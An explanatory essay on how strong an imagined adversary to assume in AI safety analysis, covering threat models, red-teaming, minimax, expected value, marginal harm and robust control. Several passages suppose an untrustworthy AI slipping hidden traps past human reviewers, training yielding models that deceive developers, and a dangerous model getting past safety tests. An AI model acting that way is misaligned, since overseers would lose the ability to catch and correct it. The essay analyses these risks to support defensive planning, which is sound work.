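# How strong to make the imagined adversary in AI safety analysis

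## What an imagined adversary is and what its strength decides

In safety and security analysis, an adversary is the opponent against which someone tests a claim that a system is safe. It may be a burglar, a foreign intelligence service or an AI model that works against its own operators. Control engineers also use the word for unfavourable disturbances, such as a gust of wind that always comes from the worst direction. Most adversaries are imagined. An analyst writes down what the adversary wants and can do, then works out or tests whether the system would withstand it. Nuclear regulators and cryptographers have done this for decades. AI developers now do it when they argue that a model is safe to release, and the strength of their argument depends heavily on how strong an adversary they imagine.

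"Safe" is always short for "safe against this adversary", but in ordinary speech the choice of adversary is easy to overlook. In *Secrets and Lies*, a book on computer security, Bruce Schneier answers the vendor's claim that a system is secure by asking "Secure from whom?" and "Secure against what?" A secure operating system probably does not survive a hand grenade on the processor, and it does nothing about a video camera behind the keyboard. Its designers decided, knowingly or not, which attacks to prevent and which to ignore. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing whether machine-learning models resist inputs built to fool them, treats a stated adversary as a condition of doing science. Without one, the claim that a defence works either cannot be refuted or can be refuted by anyone with an attack the designer never considered.

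### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written description of the adversary. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the adversary's position (outsider, user or supplier of a component) and persistence. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six dimensions, including the stage of a system's life at which the adversary gets in. Nearly all of these fit under five headings: goal, knowledge, access, ability and effort.

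A medicine bottle illustrates all five features of an adversary (goal, knowledge, access, ability and effort). In the test for child-resistant caps in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a tester hands closed packages to pairs of small children and asks the children to try to open them. For AI, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes the goal, knowledge and access of an adversary who attacks an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows ability and effort most clearly, through an adversary who wants to copy a model by training a cheaper one on its answers.

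| Part | What it settles | Child-resistant cap | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success for the adversary | Getting the package open | Making an agent act outside its assigned purpose |
| Knowledge | What the adversary knows about the system and its protections | No instruction for five minutes, then one demonstration | The agent's general purpose and its tools |
| Access | Which parts of the system the adversary can reach | The closed package, out of its shop box | The agent's input, as a user or through the emails and web pages it reads |
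| Ability | What skill and equipment the adversary brings | The hands and teeth of a healthy child aged 42 to 51 months | Enough computing power to process the answers and train a copy |
| Effort | How much the adversary can spend | Two periods of five minutes | A fixed number of queries and of distinct prompts |

An affordance is anything that an analysis or a test allows the adversary to know, use or do. For example, the children in the package test may bang the package, pry at it, and talk to and watch each other. If a child has not tried using their teeth in the first five minutes, the tester mentions before the second five minutes that teeth are allowed. No child may try to open the other child's package. Each of these rules is a choice that makes the adversary a little stronger or weaker.

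What a threat model leaves out matters as much as what it includes. The cap test, for example, doesn't cover a seven-year-old sibling. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* assumes that the adversary cannot change the agent's configuration or its protections, and it excludes compromise of the hosting infrastructure or of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). An agent could pass every test under this threat model and still have no defence against a dishonest system administrator.

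AI developers often run such tests as red-team exercises, in which people or programs play the adversary. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls the threat model the core design feature of these exercises because it determines which tests are "fair game" and what counts as a harmful result. CSET compares this to a bank hiring a team to break into its vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone talking their way in gives it personnel files. In the second case, lockpicks might be counterproductive because they would make the staff suspicious. One of CSET's AI cases involves no attacker, only ordinary users with no legal training who get false legal advice from a chatbot and act on it. A red team equipped to look for data theft would probably miss that problem.

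Red-teaming software comes with its own threat model. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, runs a ready-made set of prompts built around one family of attacks. This is convenient, but a fixed list does not react to what the model does, so it represents an adversary who never adapts, even if the team had a different one in mind. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, leaves far more choices to testers, who must supply their own data and code. A team without programmers may therefore end up testing against the adversary that a tool's developer imagined.

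### Why guarantees nest, and where nesting stops

Suppose B is a set of adversaries and A is a smaller set inside it. A design that keeps harm below some limit against every adversary in B also does so against every adversary in A, because each of them belongs to B as well. Write H(d, a) for the most harm that adversary a can do when the developer uses design d. Then, whenever A lies inside B,

$$\max_{a \in A} H(d,a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B} H(d,b).$$

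A defense that holds against a weak adversary may not hold against a stronger one. In the chapter *Security Policies and Countermeasures*, Schneier says that business computers must resist hackers, criminals and industrial competitors, while military computers must resist all of those plus enemy militaries. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that robustness against an adversary who knows everything about a model implies robustness against one who can only send it queries, but not the other way round.

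Testing a system against a strong adversary can also provide evidence about random failures. Take a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. If a powerful adversary searches for the failure and cannot produce it, that is strong evidence that chance will not produce it either. The reverse inference does not hold, and Wang and colleagues warn that evidence of robustness to random corruption cannot serve as evidence of robustness to an adversary who adapts.

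One analysis of a strong adversary can settle many cases, but adversaries cannot all be ranked from weaker to stronger. A vault that stops the bank's cat burglar may still open for its smooth talker, because the two have different skills. Similarly, an adversary that knows everything about a model may have only an hour, while one that knows nothing may have a year. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes for this reason that attack success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives. An analyst who worries about both the burglar and the talker has to include both in the set of adversaries.

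A guarantee against a stronger adversary also covers weaker ones, but a red-team exercise gives no guarantee because it only samples what an adversary might do. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that blocked the usual tools of a fully informed adversary but failed against an attack that used only queries and answers. The testers had assumed the stronger adversary but simulated it poorly.

The larger difficulty is that adding adversaries to the set tends to reduce usefulness, the legitimate value that a system still delivers once its protections are in place. Each added adversary can rule out designs that passed before, but it can't make new ones pass. A pass then gives more assurance, the justified confidence that the system will be safe in actual use. Nesting ranks guarantees by how much they cover and doesn't account for lost usefulness, so it can't by itself show that the strongest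 adversary is the best choice.

### Too strong and too weak

An adversary with no limits can corrupt the data a model runs on or alter its weights directly, and defences against misleading inputs don't help with either. A developer who required a model to withstand such an adversary before release would never release one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats unconstrained adversaries as sanity checks rather than realistic threat models, since they can typically get past any defence.

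Defences have drawbacks well short of that extreme. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, describes an inherent trade-off between a model's robustness and its accuracy: some of the most promising ways to harden a classifier also make it wrong more often on ordinary inputs. For language models, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences and found that simple rule-based filters reduced capability and speed the least. Conservative methods, in which a model reviews requests before answering, can substantially reduce helpfulness and reasoning, and the paper recommends them only where the stakes are high.

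Protection that makes a product too hard to use can also make it less safe, and the best evidence comes from medicine bottles. Many adults could not manage the early child-resistant caps. *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), a rule from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, cites a survey of about 3,000 consumers. Of the 313 who left the cap off, 42% gave difficulty as the reason, as did 59% of the 232 who had swapped it for an ordinary cap. In a separate study of medicines that young children had swallowed by accident, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging but were no longer in a properly closed child-resistant package when the child got to them.

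CPSC's remedy changed the adult test and kept the children's ages and pass marks: at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% over the full ten. Under the old test, 90% of a panel of adults aged 18 to 45 had to open and reclose the package within five minutes. Under the new one, the panel is aged 50 to 70, and its members must also open and reclose a package within one minute. The commission had imagined the child well enough but had overestimated the parent's dexterity. Assuming a weaker child would have been an easy fix to choose, but the wrong one. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* includes a similar check on usefulness. It tests harmless requests that fall outside an agent's job alongside the attacks, because a protection has to tell the two apart.

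The opposite error, assuming too weak an adversary, is harder to see because everything passes the test. Vassilev and colleagues recount that machine learning researchers have repeatedly published defences they had tested against relatively weak adversaries, and that more powerful attacks then broke them. Carlini and colleagues call success against an adversary who does not know the defence exists an "absolute bare-minimum" that in no way suggests the defence will hold later.

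Libon and colleagues show that a small change to the assumed adversary can overturn a result. They retested a published defence against model copying which, at the settings they studied, had cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the original model's by 20%. Its designers had assumed an adversary who asked each question once and trained on the answers as given. Libon and colleagues let the adversary clean up the answers on its own computers before training, which the original assumptions did not rule out. The copy's accuracy rose significantly above the published figure. They worry more generally that lawyers, regulators and owners may rely on a defence that passed its test without knowing which adversary it was tested against, and that a defence that overstates its coverage can displace better ones and leave its owner worse off than having no defence.

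The usual first remedy is to describe the adversary in writing. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, and adds that it is valuable to name the threat actors they considered and the assumptions they made. This lets other people object if the adversary seems too strong or too weak, though it doesn't ensure that the strength is right.

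### A service with three possible adversaries

Suppose a developer has built an AI service that answers questions about medicine, chemistry and computing. The developer can offer the service with light screening, which refuses openly harmful requests and lets nearly everything else through. Or the developer can use strict screening, which examines every question and answer and refuses when in doubt, so a pharmacist with an honest question about overdoses will sometimes get no answer. The developer can also decide not to offer the service.

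Three adversaries might try to get the service to help with a serious harm when it ought to refuse. The casual misuser has one account and one evening, and doesn't know how the screening works. The persistent group has many accounts and several months. It is an adaptive attacker, because its members compare notes and change their approach after each refusal. The state-level team can do all of this and also has specialists, a large budget and perhaps somebody inside the company. Each adversary can do whatever a weaker one can, so in this example, unlike the bank's, a guarantee that holds against one adversary also holds against any weaker one.

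The developer designs light screening to stop the casual misuser and strict screening to stop the persistent group as well, but does not claim that either would stop the state-level team. Only withholding the service would keep that team from using it, and this would keep the pharmacist from using it too. If the developer plans only for the casual misuser, light screening passes, but the developer learns nothing about the group. If the developer insists on a guarantee against the state-level team, the service never opens. The best of the three options depends on what each outcome is worth, how likely each adversary is and what rule the developer uses to weigh them.

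## Deciding whether to plan for the worst case

Before developers choose a rule for weighing adversaries, they need to know whether anything is optimising against the system, which means searching for whatever makes it fail and then using what the search finds. A burglar who tries every window of a house is doing this, whereas a hailstorm can break a window without searching for a weak one.

Opponents and accidents call for different defences. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. The defender should concentrate the money where it achieves most if damage occurs by chance, but spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent chooses where to strike. Both answers differ from the common practice of dividing the money proportionally.

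A search can expose a flaw without being hostile. People looking for the cheapest ticket don't want to hurt the airline, but they will find its pricing mistake far sooner than people buying tickets at random would.

### Five reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2021 that people in AI safety often assume the worst case, and that they confuse several reasons for doing so. Each reason calls for a different answer when somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched.

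The most direct reason to plan for the worst case is that something is optimising against the developer. Suppose ten clever people check an untrustworthy AI's proposals for hidden traps. Perhaps only a tiny share of all possible proposals contain a trap that the ten would miss, but the AI chooses which one to submit, so their rarity offers little protection. If someone objects that such a proposal is far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that it is strange but add that a powerful process is selecting for proposals like it. The objector then has to show that nothing is selecting for them, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard to find.

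Things can also go badly when no adversary is choosing the outcome, because most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example is the training of AI models, in which a program adjusts a model's weights little by little to improve its score. Evan Hubinger and colleagues have argued that this process has more routes to a model that deceives its developers than to one that reliably shares their goals. Even if they are right, training is not an opponent picking the worst model, so if half the models it might reach were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one. If a critic calls a bad outcome far-fetched, the way to answer is therefore to argue that bad models make up a larger share of the possibilities than the critic thinks.

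Shlegeris admits he confused these two reasons until shortly before writing about them. The mistake matters in practice. Making training less likely to produce a dangerous model is real progress. But once a dangerous model exists, blocking only some of its ways past the safety tests achieves very little, because the model can use the rest.

Repeating a risky process can make a rare bad outcome likely, as an adversary would. One reader of Shlegeris's list pointed out that developers may keep training new models until they produce a dangerous one. If each training run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a model, a hundred runs have about a 10% chance of producing at least one, and a thousand runs have about a 63% chance.

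Cryptographers assume the worst so that their methods apply generally. When they design a way to send private messages, they suppose that an eavesdropper reads everything the two parties send. Usually nobody does, but a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. A cryptographer can therefore agree that the scenario is unlikely and still plan for it, at least until someone shows that the assumption makes the problem unsolvable. Some alignment researchers similarly design training methods on the assumption that they will have no tools for interpreting a model's inner workings. They may well expect to have such tools, but they want a method that doesn't depend on them.

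A researcher may also concentrate on bad scenarios because work counts for more there. Shlegeris takes this idea from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve that depends on the gap between the work done, *w*, and the difficulty of the problem, *k*:

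$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-k)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dw} = p(1-p).$$

A little extra work then adds most to the chance of success when *p* is one half, and about 1/25 as much when *p* is 1% or 99%. In the dialogue, a security expert considers a start-up whose odds are a million to one against. Tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, but the chance of success would still round to zero. The same improvement would raise another project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

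If effort helps most when the odds of disaster are about even, someone who thinks disaster unlikely should work on scenarios worse than the one they expect, and someone who thinks it likely should work on better ones. A researcher who chooses a scenario for this reason can agree that it is far-fetched, because they chose it as the place where effort helps most. That place may not be at exactly even odds, however. One reader replied that if everybody else is working on the even-odds scenarios and nobody on those with a 90% chance of disaster, the next researcher may do more good on the neglected ones.

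The last of the five reasons is that many small failures add up. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is very likely to infiltrate the team that labels an AI system's training data, but thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and that preventing them is worth some people's time. A software engineer among the readers described the same problem at a mortgage start-up whose product relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each worked exactly 95% of the time and failed independently, all twelve would be working at once only 54% of the time. So the fact that a particular failure probably won't happen is not a reason to ignore it. Another reader added that more ordinary causes, such as a disgruntled employee, a software bug or a careless intern, can corrupt data too.

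Shlegeris reports Mary Phuong's suggestion that the list reduces to two questions: when should people believe that things will go badly, and when should they focus their efforts on cases where things do? Someone deciding whether to release a system needs to answer the first. An opponent, a set of mostly bad possibilities, or many small failures can each make harm likely. Generality and marginal impact may justify a research project, but they are not evidence that the system will fail.

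### Impossible problems and unacceptable answers

A worst-case analysis may have no useful answer, even when there is an opponent to plan for. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, was the most persistent critic among Shlegeris's readers. Steinhardt expected most such assumptions to make machine-learning problems entirely impossible (*All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*).

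Part of the argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every pattern the data could have. Suppose a model has learned from a million photographs to tell cats from dogs. An adversary that decides what each new photograph shows can always choose the animal the model didn't predict. Learning works only because the world is more regular than that, and a pure worst-case assumption ignores this regularity. Steinhardt therefore prefers to assume the worst about one part of a problem and something milder about the rest. This is hard to do well. Steinhardt once built a method on a few statistical assumptions and worst-case assumptions everywhere else, and found it far too brittle in practice because the statistical assumptions were unreasonable.

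Another reader answered that whether to plan for the worst case depends largely on the goal. Nobody can promise good predictions in the worst case, but a designer can sensibly aim for low regret, which means doing not much worse than the best available strategy would have done in hindsight. For example, a weather service that blends ten forecasters can, over time, come close to the best of the ten even if an adversary picks the weather, though its predictions will still be bad if all ten forecasters are hopeless. The same reader hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner would prove an equally sensible worst-case goal, but left open whether anyone could do it.

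David Dalrymple, whom *what are the no free lunch theorems* quotes, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the theorem. On Dalrymple's reading, worst-case problems are too easy: a brute-force search, which simply tries every possibility, already counts as optimal, so the worst case doesn't help anyone choose a better method. Steinhardt replied that people want an acceptable solution, and that the minimax solution will usually be "unacceptably bad". Dalrymple agreed. Finding the option with the least bad worst outcome is usually easier than finding the one that does best on average, but meeting a fixed standard in the worst case is harder than meeting it on average. Write *U*(*d*, *a*) for the payoff when the developer chooses design *d* and faces adversary *a*, and *p*(*a*) for the probability of that adversary. Then

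$$\min_a U(d,a) \;\le\; \sum_a p(a)\,U(d,a),$$

so a design that reaches the standard against the worst adversary also reaches it on average, while many designs that are good enough on average fail.

A developer who runs a worst-case analysis has to ask both which option comes out best and whether that option is any good. Very often, not releasing the product will come out best in the analysis. Steinhardt made a similar distinction between research and use when Redwood Research was trying to make a language model reliable even under attack. He thought full success was impossible with the techniques of the time, and doubted that anyone could defend a model against even a fairly restricted adversary while keeping it accurate. He was still glad that Redwood was trying, because people would learn something from the attempt. An unreachable goal may still be worth pursuing in research, even though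 it is a poor condition for releasing a product.

### Minimax, expected value and regret

The developer in the earlier example must choose between light screening, strict screening and not offering the service. Each payoff in the table is the service's usefulness minus the harm the adversary does with it, in invented units. The service has 90 units of usefulness under light screening and 85 under strict screening, which turns away some honest pharmacists. Both stop the casual misuser. The persistent group does 190 units of harm under light screening and 20 under strict screening, while the state-level team does 390 and 300 respectively.

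| | Casual misuser | Persistent group | State-level team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light screening | 90 | −100 | −300 |
| Strict screening | 85 | 65 | −215 |
| Not offering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under minimax, the developer looks at the worst payoff in each row and chooses the row where it is highest:

$$d_{\text{minimax}} = \arg\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\, U(d,a).$$

Some authors call this rule maximin when it is applied to payoffs instead of harms. If only casual misusers count, light screening has the best worst-case payoff, 90. If the persistent group is added, the worst payoffs become −100 for light screening, 65 for strict screening and 0 for not offering the service, so strict screening is chosen. If the state-level team is added too, they become −300, −215 and 0, so the developer doesn't offer the service. The service and the screening are the same in all three cases, so the choice changes only because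 the list of adversaries grows.

The minimax rule ignores probabilities, and the economist John Harsanyi objected to it for this reason in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid in New York, the other interesting and well paid in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Because death is worse than boredom, minimax requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. The rule would also forbid most trips outside the house, since they too carry some risk of death.

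Unlike a plane crash, an attack by a state-level team is deliberate. The team will look for the service's weakest point, and it would be foolish to assume that they will miss it. But such a team may be quite unlikely to take an interest in this particular service. The payoff table already treats these two issues separately. Each number is the payoff if the adversary attacks and does its worst, so the developer can still use probabilities for which adversary attacks.

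Expected value does this by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results:

$$d_{\text{expected}} = \arg\max_{d}\,\sum_{a} p(a)\,U(d,a).$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for the casual misuser, 0.09 for the persistent group and 0.01 for the state-level team. Light screening then has an expected value of 81 − 9 − 3 = 69, and strict screening has an expected value of 76.5 + 5.85 − 2.15 = 80.2. Not offering the service has a value of 0, so strict screening has the highest expected value of the three options.

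Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the developer can check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If the casual misuser remains ten times as likely as the persistent group and the state-level team's probability rises, strict screening is better than not offering the service until that probability reaches about 0.28. If the state-level team's probability instead stays at 0.01, light screening is better than strict screening only when the persistent group's probability falls below about 0.024. A developer who is confident that the probabilities are well within both limits doesn't need to settle the exact figures.

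When people can't assign any probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, minimax looks more attractive. Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that such uncertainty exists and may apply to artificial intelligence, but warns that serious problems arise if removing the worst case imposes high costs or risks, gives up very large benefits or creates uncertain dangers of its own. The table leaves out this problem because it assigns zero to every outcome of not offering the service. Suppose a pharmacist can't get an answer about an overdose and the patient dies. Not offering the service would then have a bad outcome too, and if that outcome were worse than −215, a developer using minimax would switch to strict screening.

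Minimax regret is a third rule. Regret is the gap between the payoff the developer gets and the best payoff available against the same adversary, and the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$d_{\text{regret}} = \arg\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\Big[\max_{d'} U(d',a) - U(d,a)\Big].$$

| Regret | Casual misuser | Persistent group | State-level team | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
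| Light screening | 0 | 165 | 300 | 300 |
| Strict screening | 5 | 0 | 215 | 215 |
| Not offering | 90 | 65 | 0 | 90 |

Like minimax, this rule leads the developer not to offer the service. It is somewhat less conservative because it counts the 90 units the developer gives up by not offering the service if only a casual misuser appears. If strict screening had a payoff of −80 against the state-level team, its largest regret would be 80, so this rule would choose it, while minimax would still choose not to offer the service. But with the original figures, the payoffs against the state-level team determine the choice under both rules, even if the chance that the team appears is one in a million.

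### When the adversary reacts to the defence

Expected value also has a weakness. Assigning adversaries probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 is a little like assuming that their behaviour doesn't depend on what they learn. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an intelligent opponent can make such probabilities wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking. The attacker expects strong defences against the top two and thinks the bottom two probably won't work, so chooses the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can still find out things that the defender doesn't know.

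In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can afford one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack costs a million lives if the defender has made no preparations. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the toll from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts it to 200,000 either way. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends protecting against B alone. Whether this is good advice depends on what the attacker can find out before choosing. The assumptions of the example lead to these expected deaths:

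| What the attacker can find out first | Protect against B only | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work (preferring A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, 40% of the time the attacker learns that B will fail and turns to A, which the defender has left open. The experts' estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but they reflected only what the defender knew, and the attacker acted on information the defender didn't have.

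Brown and Cox recommend a method between minimax and expected value. A defender who can't tell which row applies should list every set of probabilities consistent with the known facts, find each option's worst expected loss across the list, and choose the option where that loss is smallest. They call the list an uncertainty set. Here, the method selects light protection against both plans, with a worst expected loss of 144,000 lives compared with 342,000. The method becomes ordinary expected value if the list contains only one set of probabilities, and minimax if it contains every conceivable set, because one of those sets makes the worst adversary certain to appear.

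The developer of the screening service can use the same method. Suppose the developer is sure only that the state-level team's probability lies between 0 and 0.10, and the probabilities of the other two adversaries stay in a ratio of ten to one. The worst expected value is then about 53 for strict screening, 35 for light screening and 0 for not offering the service, so strict screening is the best choice. If the range extended to 0.50, not offering the service would be best. The developer therefore has to defend the top of the range rather than a single number. The choice of screening may also change that range, because strict screening may deter groups that hear about it and light screening may attract them.

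One of Shlegeris's readers similarly described security specialists as giving realistic probabilities to bad cases, knowing that an intelligent agent may make the unlikely ones likely. This approach doesn't require assuming the worst every time, but it rules out some standards that work well for accidents. For example, requiring a system to behave well on 99% of requests isn't enough if an adversary can find the remaining 1%, because they will send only those.

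### Counting only the harm that the service adds

The payoff table has a flaw that matters more than the choice of rule. It counts all the harm that the state-level team does while using the service as caused by the service, and it gives not offering the service a payoff of 0, as though the team would then stop. A team with specialists and a large budget would probably carry on without the service.

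Suppose the team could do 290 units of harm without the service. Under strict screening it does 300, so the service's marginal harm (the harm it adds beyond what the same adversary could do anyway) is 10. Under light screening the marginal harm is 100. Suppose also that the persistent group could do no harm without the service, so its column stays the same.

| Payoffs with marginal harm | Casual misuser | Persistent group | State-level team |
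|---|---|---|---|
| Light screening | 90 | −100 | −10 |
| Strict screening | 85 | 65 | 75 |
| Not offering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst payoffs are now −100, 65 and 0, so a developer using minimax chooses strict screening even with the state-level team still on the list. Minimax regret and expected value lead to the same choice. Strict screening would still be better than not offering the service if the marginal harm were higher than 10, as long as it was below 85, the usefulness of the service under strict screening. AI developers use a version of this argument when they decide which misusers to plan for.

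In the new table, the worst adversary for strict screening is the persistent group, although the state-level team can do everything the group can and more. Strong adversaries can often get by without the system because they can hire experts, build their own tools or buy what they need. The weakest may not manage much even with its help. A system often matters most to someone in between, who has the motive and patience to cause serious harm but lacks one thing it supplies. So although a guarantee about the total harm a stronger adversary can do also covers weaker ones, a guarantee about marginal harm does not. The developer has to check the persistent group separately, even after showing that the service adds almost nothing for the state-level team.

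Marginal harm is harder to measure than total harm because it requires an estimate of how much harm the adversary would have done without the developer's system, and the developer has an interest in a high estimate. Counting only marginal harm can also leave some harm attributed to no one. If two rival companies offer services that would help the adversary equally, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own service would change nothing, even though withdrawing both might prevent a great deal of harm.

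The strongest adversary may sometimes have the most to gain. A service that can do something no specialist can do may be worth more to a state-level team than to anyone else, because only such a team has the laboratories and staff to act on the answer. If the adversary is the AI model itself, none of the harm it does can be discounted as harm that would have happened anyway, because the adversary would not exist without the system.

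## Setting the size of the uncertainty: methods from control engineering and statistics

A developer who knows an adversary's probability only to within a range has to justify the top of that range. Engineers who design autopilots and chemical plants have to justify a similar limit, because a real machine always differs somewhat from the model used to design it. They describe the possible differences with an uncertainty set, which in engineering usually means a range of disturbances or models rather than a list of probabilities like Brown and Cox's. If the set is too small, the machine may meet a case outside it, but a set that is too large makes the machine slow, expensive or impossible to build.

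### Feedback and the small-gain condition

Feedback control means measuring what a system is doing, comparing it with what it should be doing, and correcting the difference. Someone adjusting a shower does this by hand. Engineers call the controlled system (here, the pipes and the water) the plant, and the person or device that makes the corrections the controller.

Corrections can make matters worse if they take effect late. Suppose water takes a few seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. A bather finds the water cold, turns the tap, feels no change and turns it further. Then the hot water arrives, and the bather turns the tap too far the other way. If each swing is larger than the last, the loop is unstable, which can be fatal in an aircraft.

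Robust control is the branch of engineering that allows for differences between a real system, called the plant, and its model. It treats design as a minimax game against nature, an imagined opponent. The designer chooses a controller, and the opponent, knowing this choice, picks the worst plant in the uncertainty set, which contains every plant the design must handle. The designer wins if the feedback loop stays stable whichever plant the opponent picks.

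The small-gain condition is a simple test of who wins. A disturbance travels round a feedback loop, and if it comes back smaller after every lap, it dies away. Write Δ for the unknown error in the model and *M* for everything else in the loop, including the controller. If each part is stable on its own, the loop is stable whenever

$$\|M\|_\infty\,\|\Delta\|_\infty < 1.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is a part's gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify a steady oscillation of any frequency. To cover the set of all stable errors with a gain of up to δ, the designer needs $\|M\|_\infty < 1/\delta$, so doubling δ halves the gain allowed in the rest of the loop. The condition is also exact for this set, because if the gain of *M* exceeds 1/δ, some error in the set makes the loop unstable.

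Suppose an automatic mixer raises its setting by *K* degrees per second for every degree that the water is too cold. The designer wants to allow for a delay of up to τ seconds. For an oscillation of frequency ω, ignoring the delay causes a relative error of at most ωτ, and the rest of the loop has a gain of $K/\sqrt{\omega^2+K^2}$. The small-gain condition then becomes

$$\sup_{\omega}\;\omega\tau\,\frac{K}{\sqrt{\omega^2+K^2}} \;=\; K\tau \;<\; 1.$$

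To cover delays of up to one second, the designer must keep *K* below 1. With no delay, a mixer at that limit halves a temperature error in about 0.7 seconds. To cover delays of up to four seconds, the designer must keep *K* below 0.25, and halving the error with no delay then takes about 2.8 seconds. Everyone who buys the mixer designed for four-second delays gets the slower response, including people whose pipes have hardly any delay.

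The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If delay were the only possible error, the mixer would stay stable until *K*τ reached π/2, or about 1.57. The small-gain limit is lower because the set also contains every other error of the same size, including one that makes the water get colder for as long as the tap is turning towards hot. A designer who knows that the pipes can't do this but keeps to the small-gain limit gives up more than a third of the available speed. Chen and Zhou (1998), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, give this kind of overestimate as one reason worst-case measures of robustness can be quite conservative.

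### Buying protection by degrees

Planners rarely expect everything to go wrong at once. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks done in sequence, each of which normally takes 10 days but may take 15. The project will take 100 days if nothing is delayed and 150 if every task takes as long as it can. In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to plan for something in between. The planner sets a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and prepares for the worst case in which at most Γ of the uncertain quantities reach their limits. Bertsimas and Sim called what the planner gives up for this protection the price of robustness.

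If each task independently has a 10% chance of running five days late, the planner has these choices:

| Budget Γ | Promised time | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 65% |
| 1 | 105 days | 26% |
| 2 | 110 days | 7% |
| 3 | 115 days | 1.3% |
| 4 | 120 days | 0.16% |
| 10 | 150 days | 0 |

Raising the budget from zero to four adds 20 days and removes nearly all the risk. Raising it from four to ten adds another 30 days and removes a risk of about one in 600.

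These chances depend on the delays being independent. A rival who bribes the workers on all ten tasks can make them all late together, and a planner with a budget of four will then miss the deadline by 30 days. Against a rival, the planner has to justify Γ as an estimate of how many tasks the rival can disrupt, which makes Γ part of the threat model. The developer of the screening service could set a budget in the same way, by assuming that the persistent group controls at most a certain number of accounts.

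*A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) applies the budget to setting prices when demand forecasts may be wrong. The seller's profit margin must hold even if demand for up to Γ products deviates as far as the forecasts allow. Assuming this for every product at once would be too conservative.

*Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) shows that in some problems, raising the budget Γ beyond a certain threshold doesn't change the best solution. If an analyst finds that the threshold is five, they don't need to settle whether the adversary can disrupt six things or nine.

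Protection that looks excessive can also be useful when the model is wrong. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, tested this on an investor who divides money between cash and ten share and bond indices, using 300 months of past returns. The investor wants a high average return and a low chance of losing money. A larger uncertainty set generally lowers both the expected return and the chance of a loss. They solved the problem with three kinds of set, one of them a budget set, at 200 sizes each. For comparison, they found the best portfolios exactly, assuming that future returns would follow the same pattern as past ones. The 600 robust problems took less than ten minutes in total, while eight exact ones took more than five hours.

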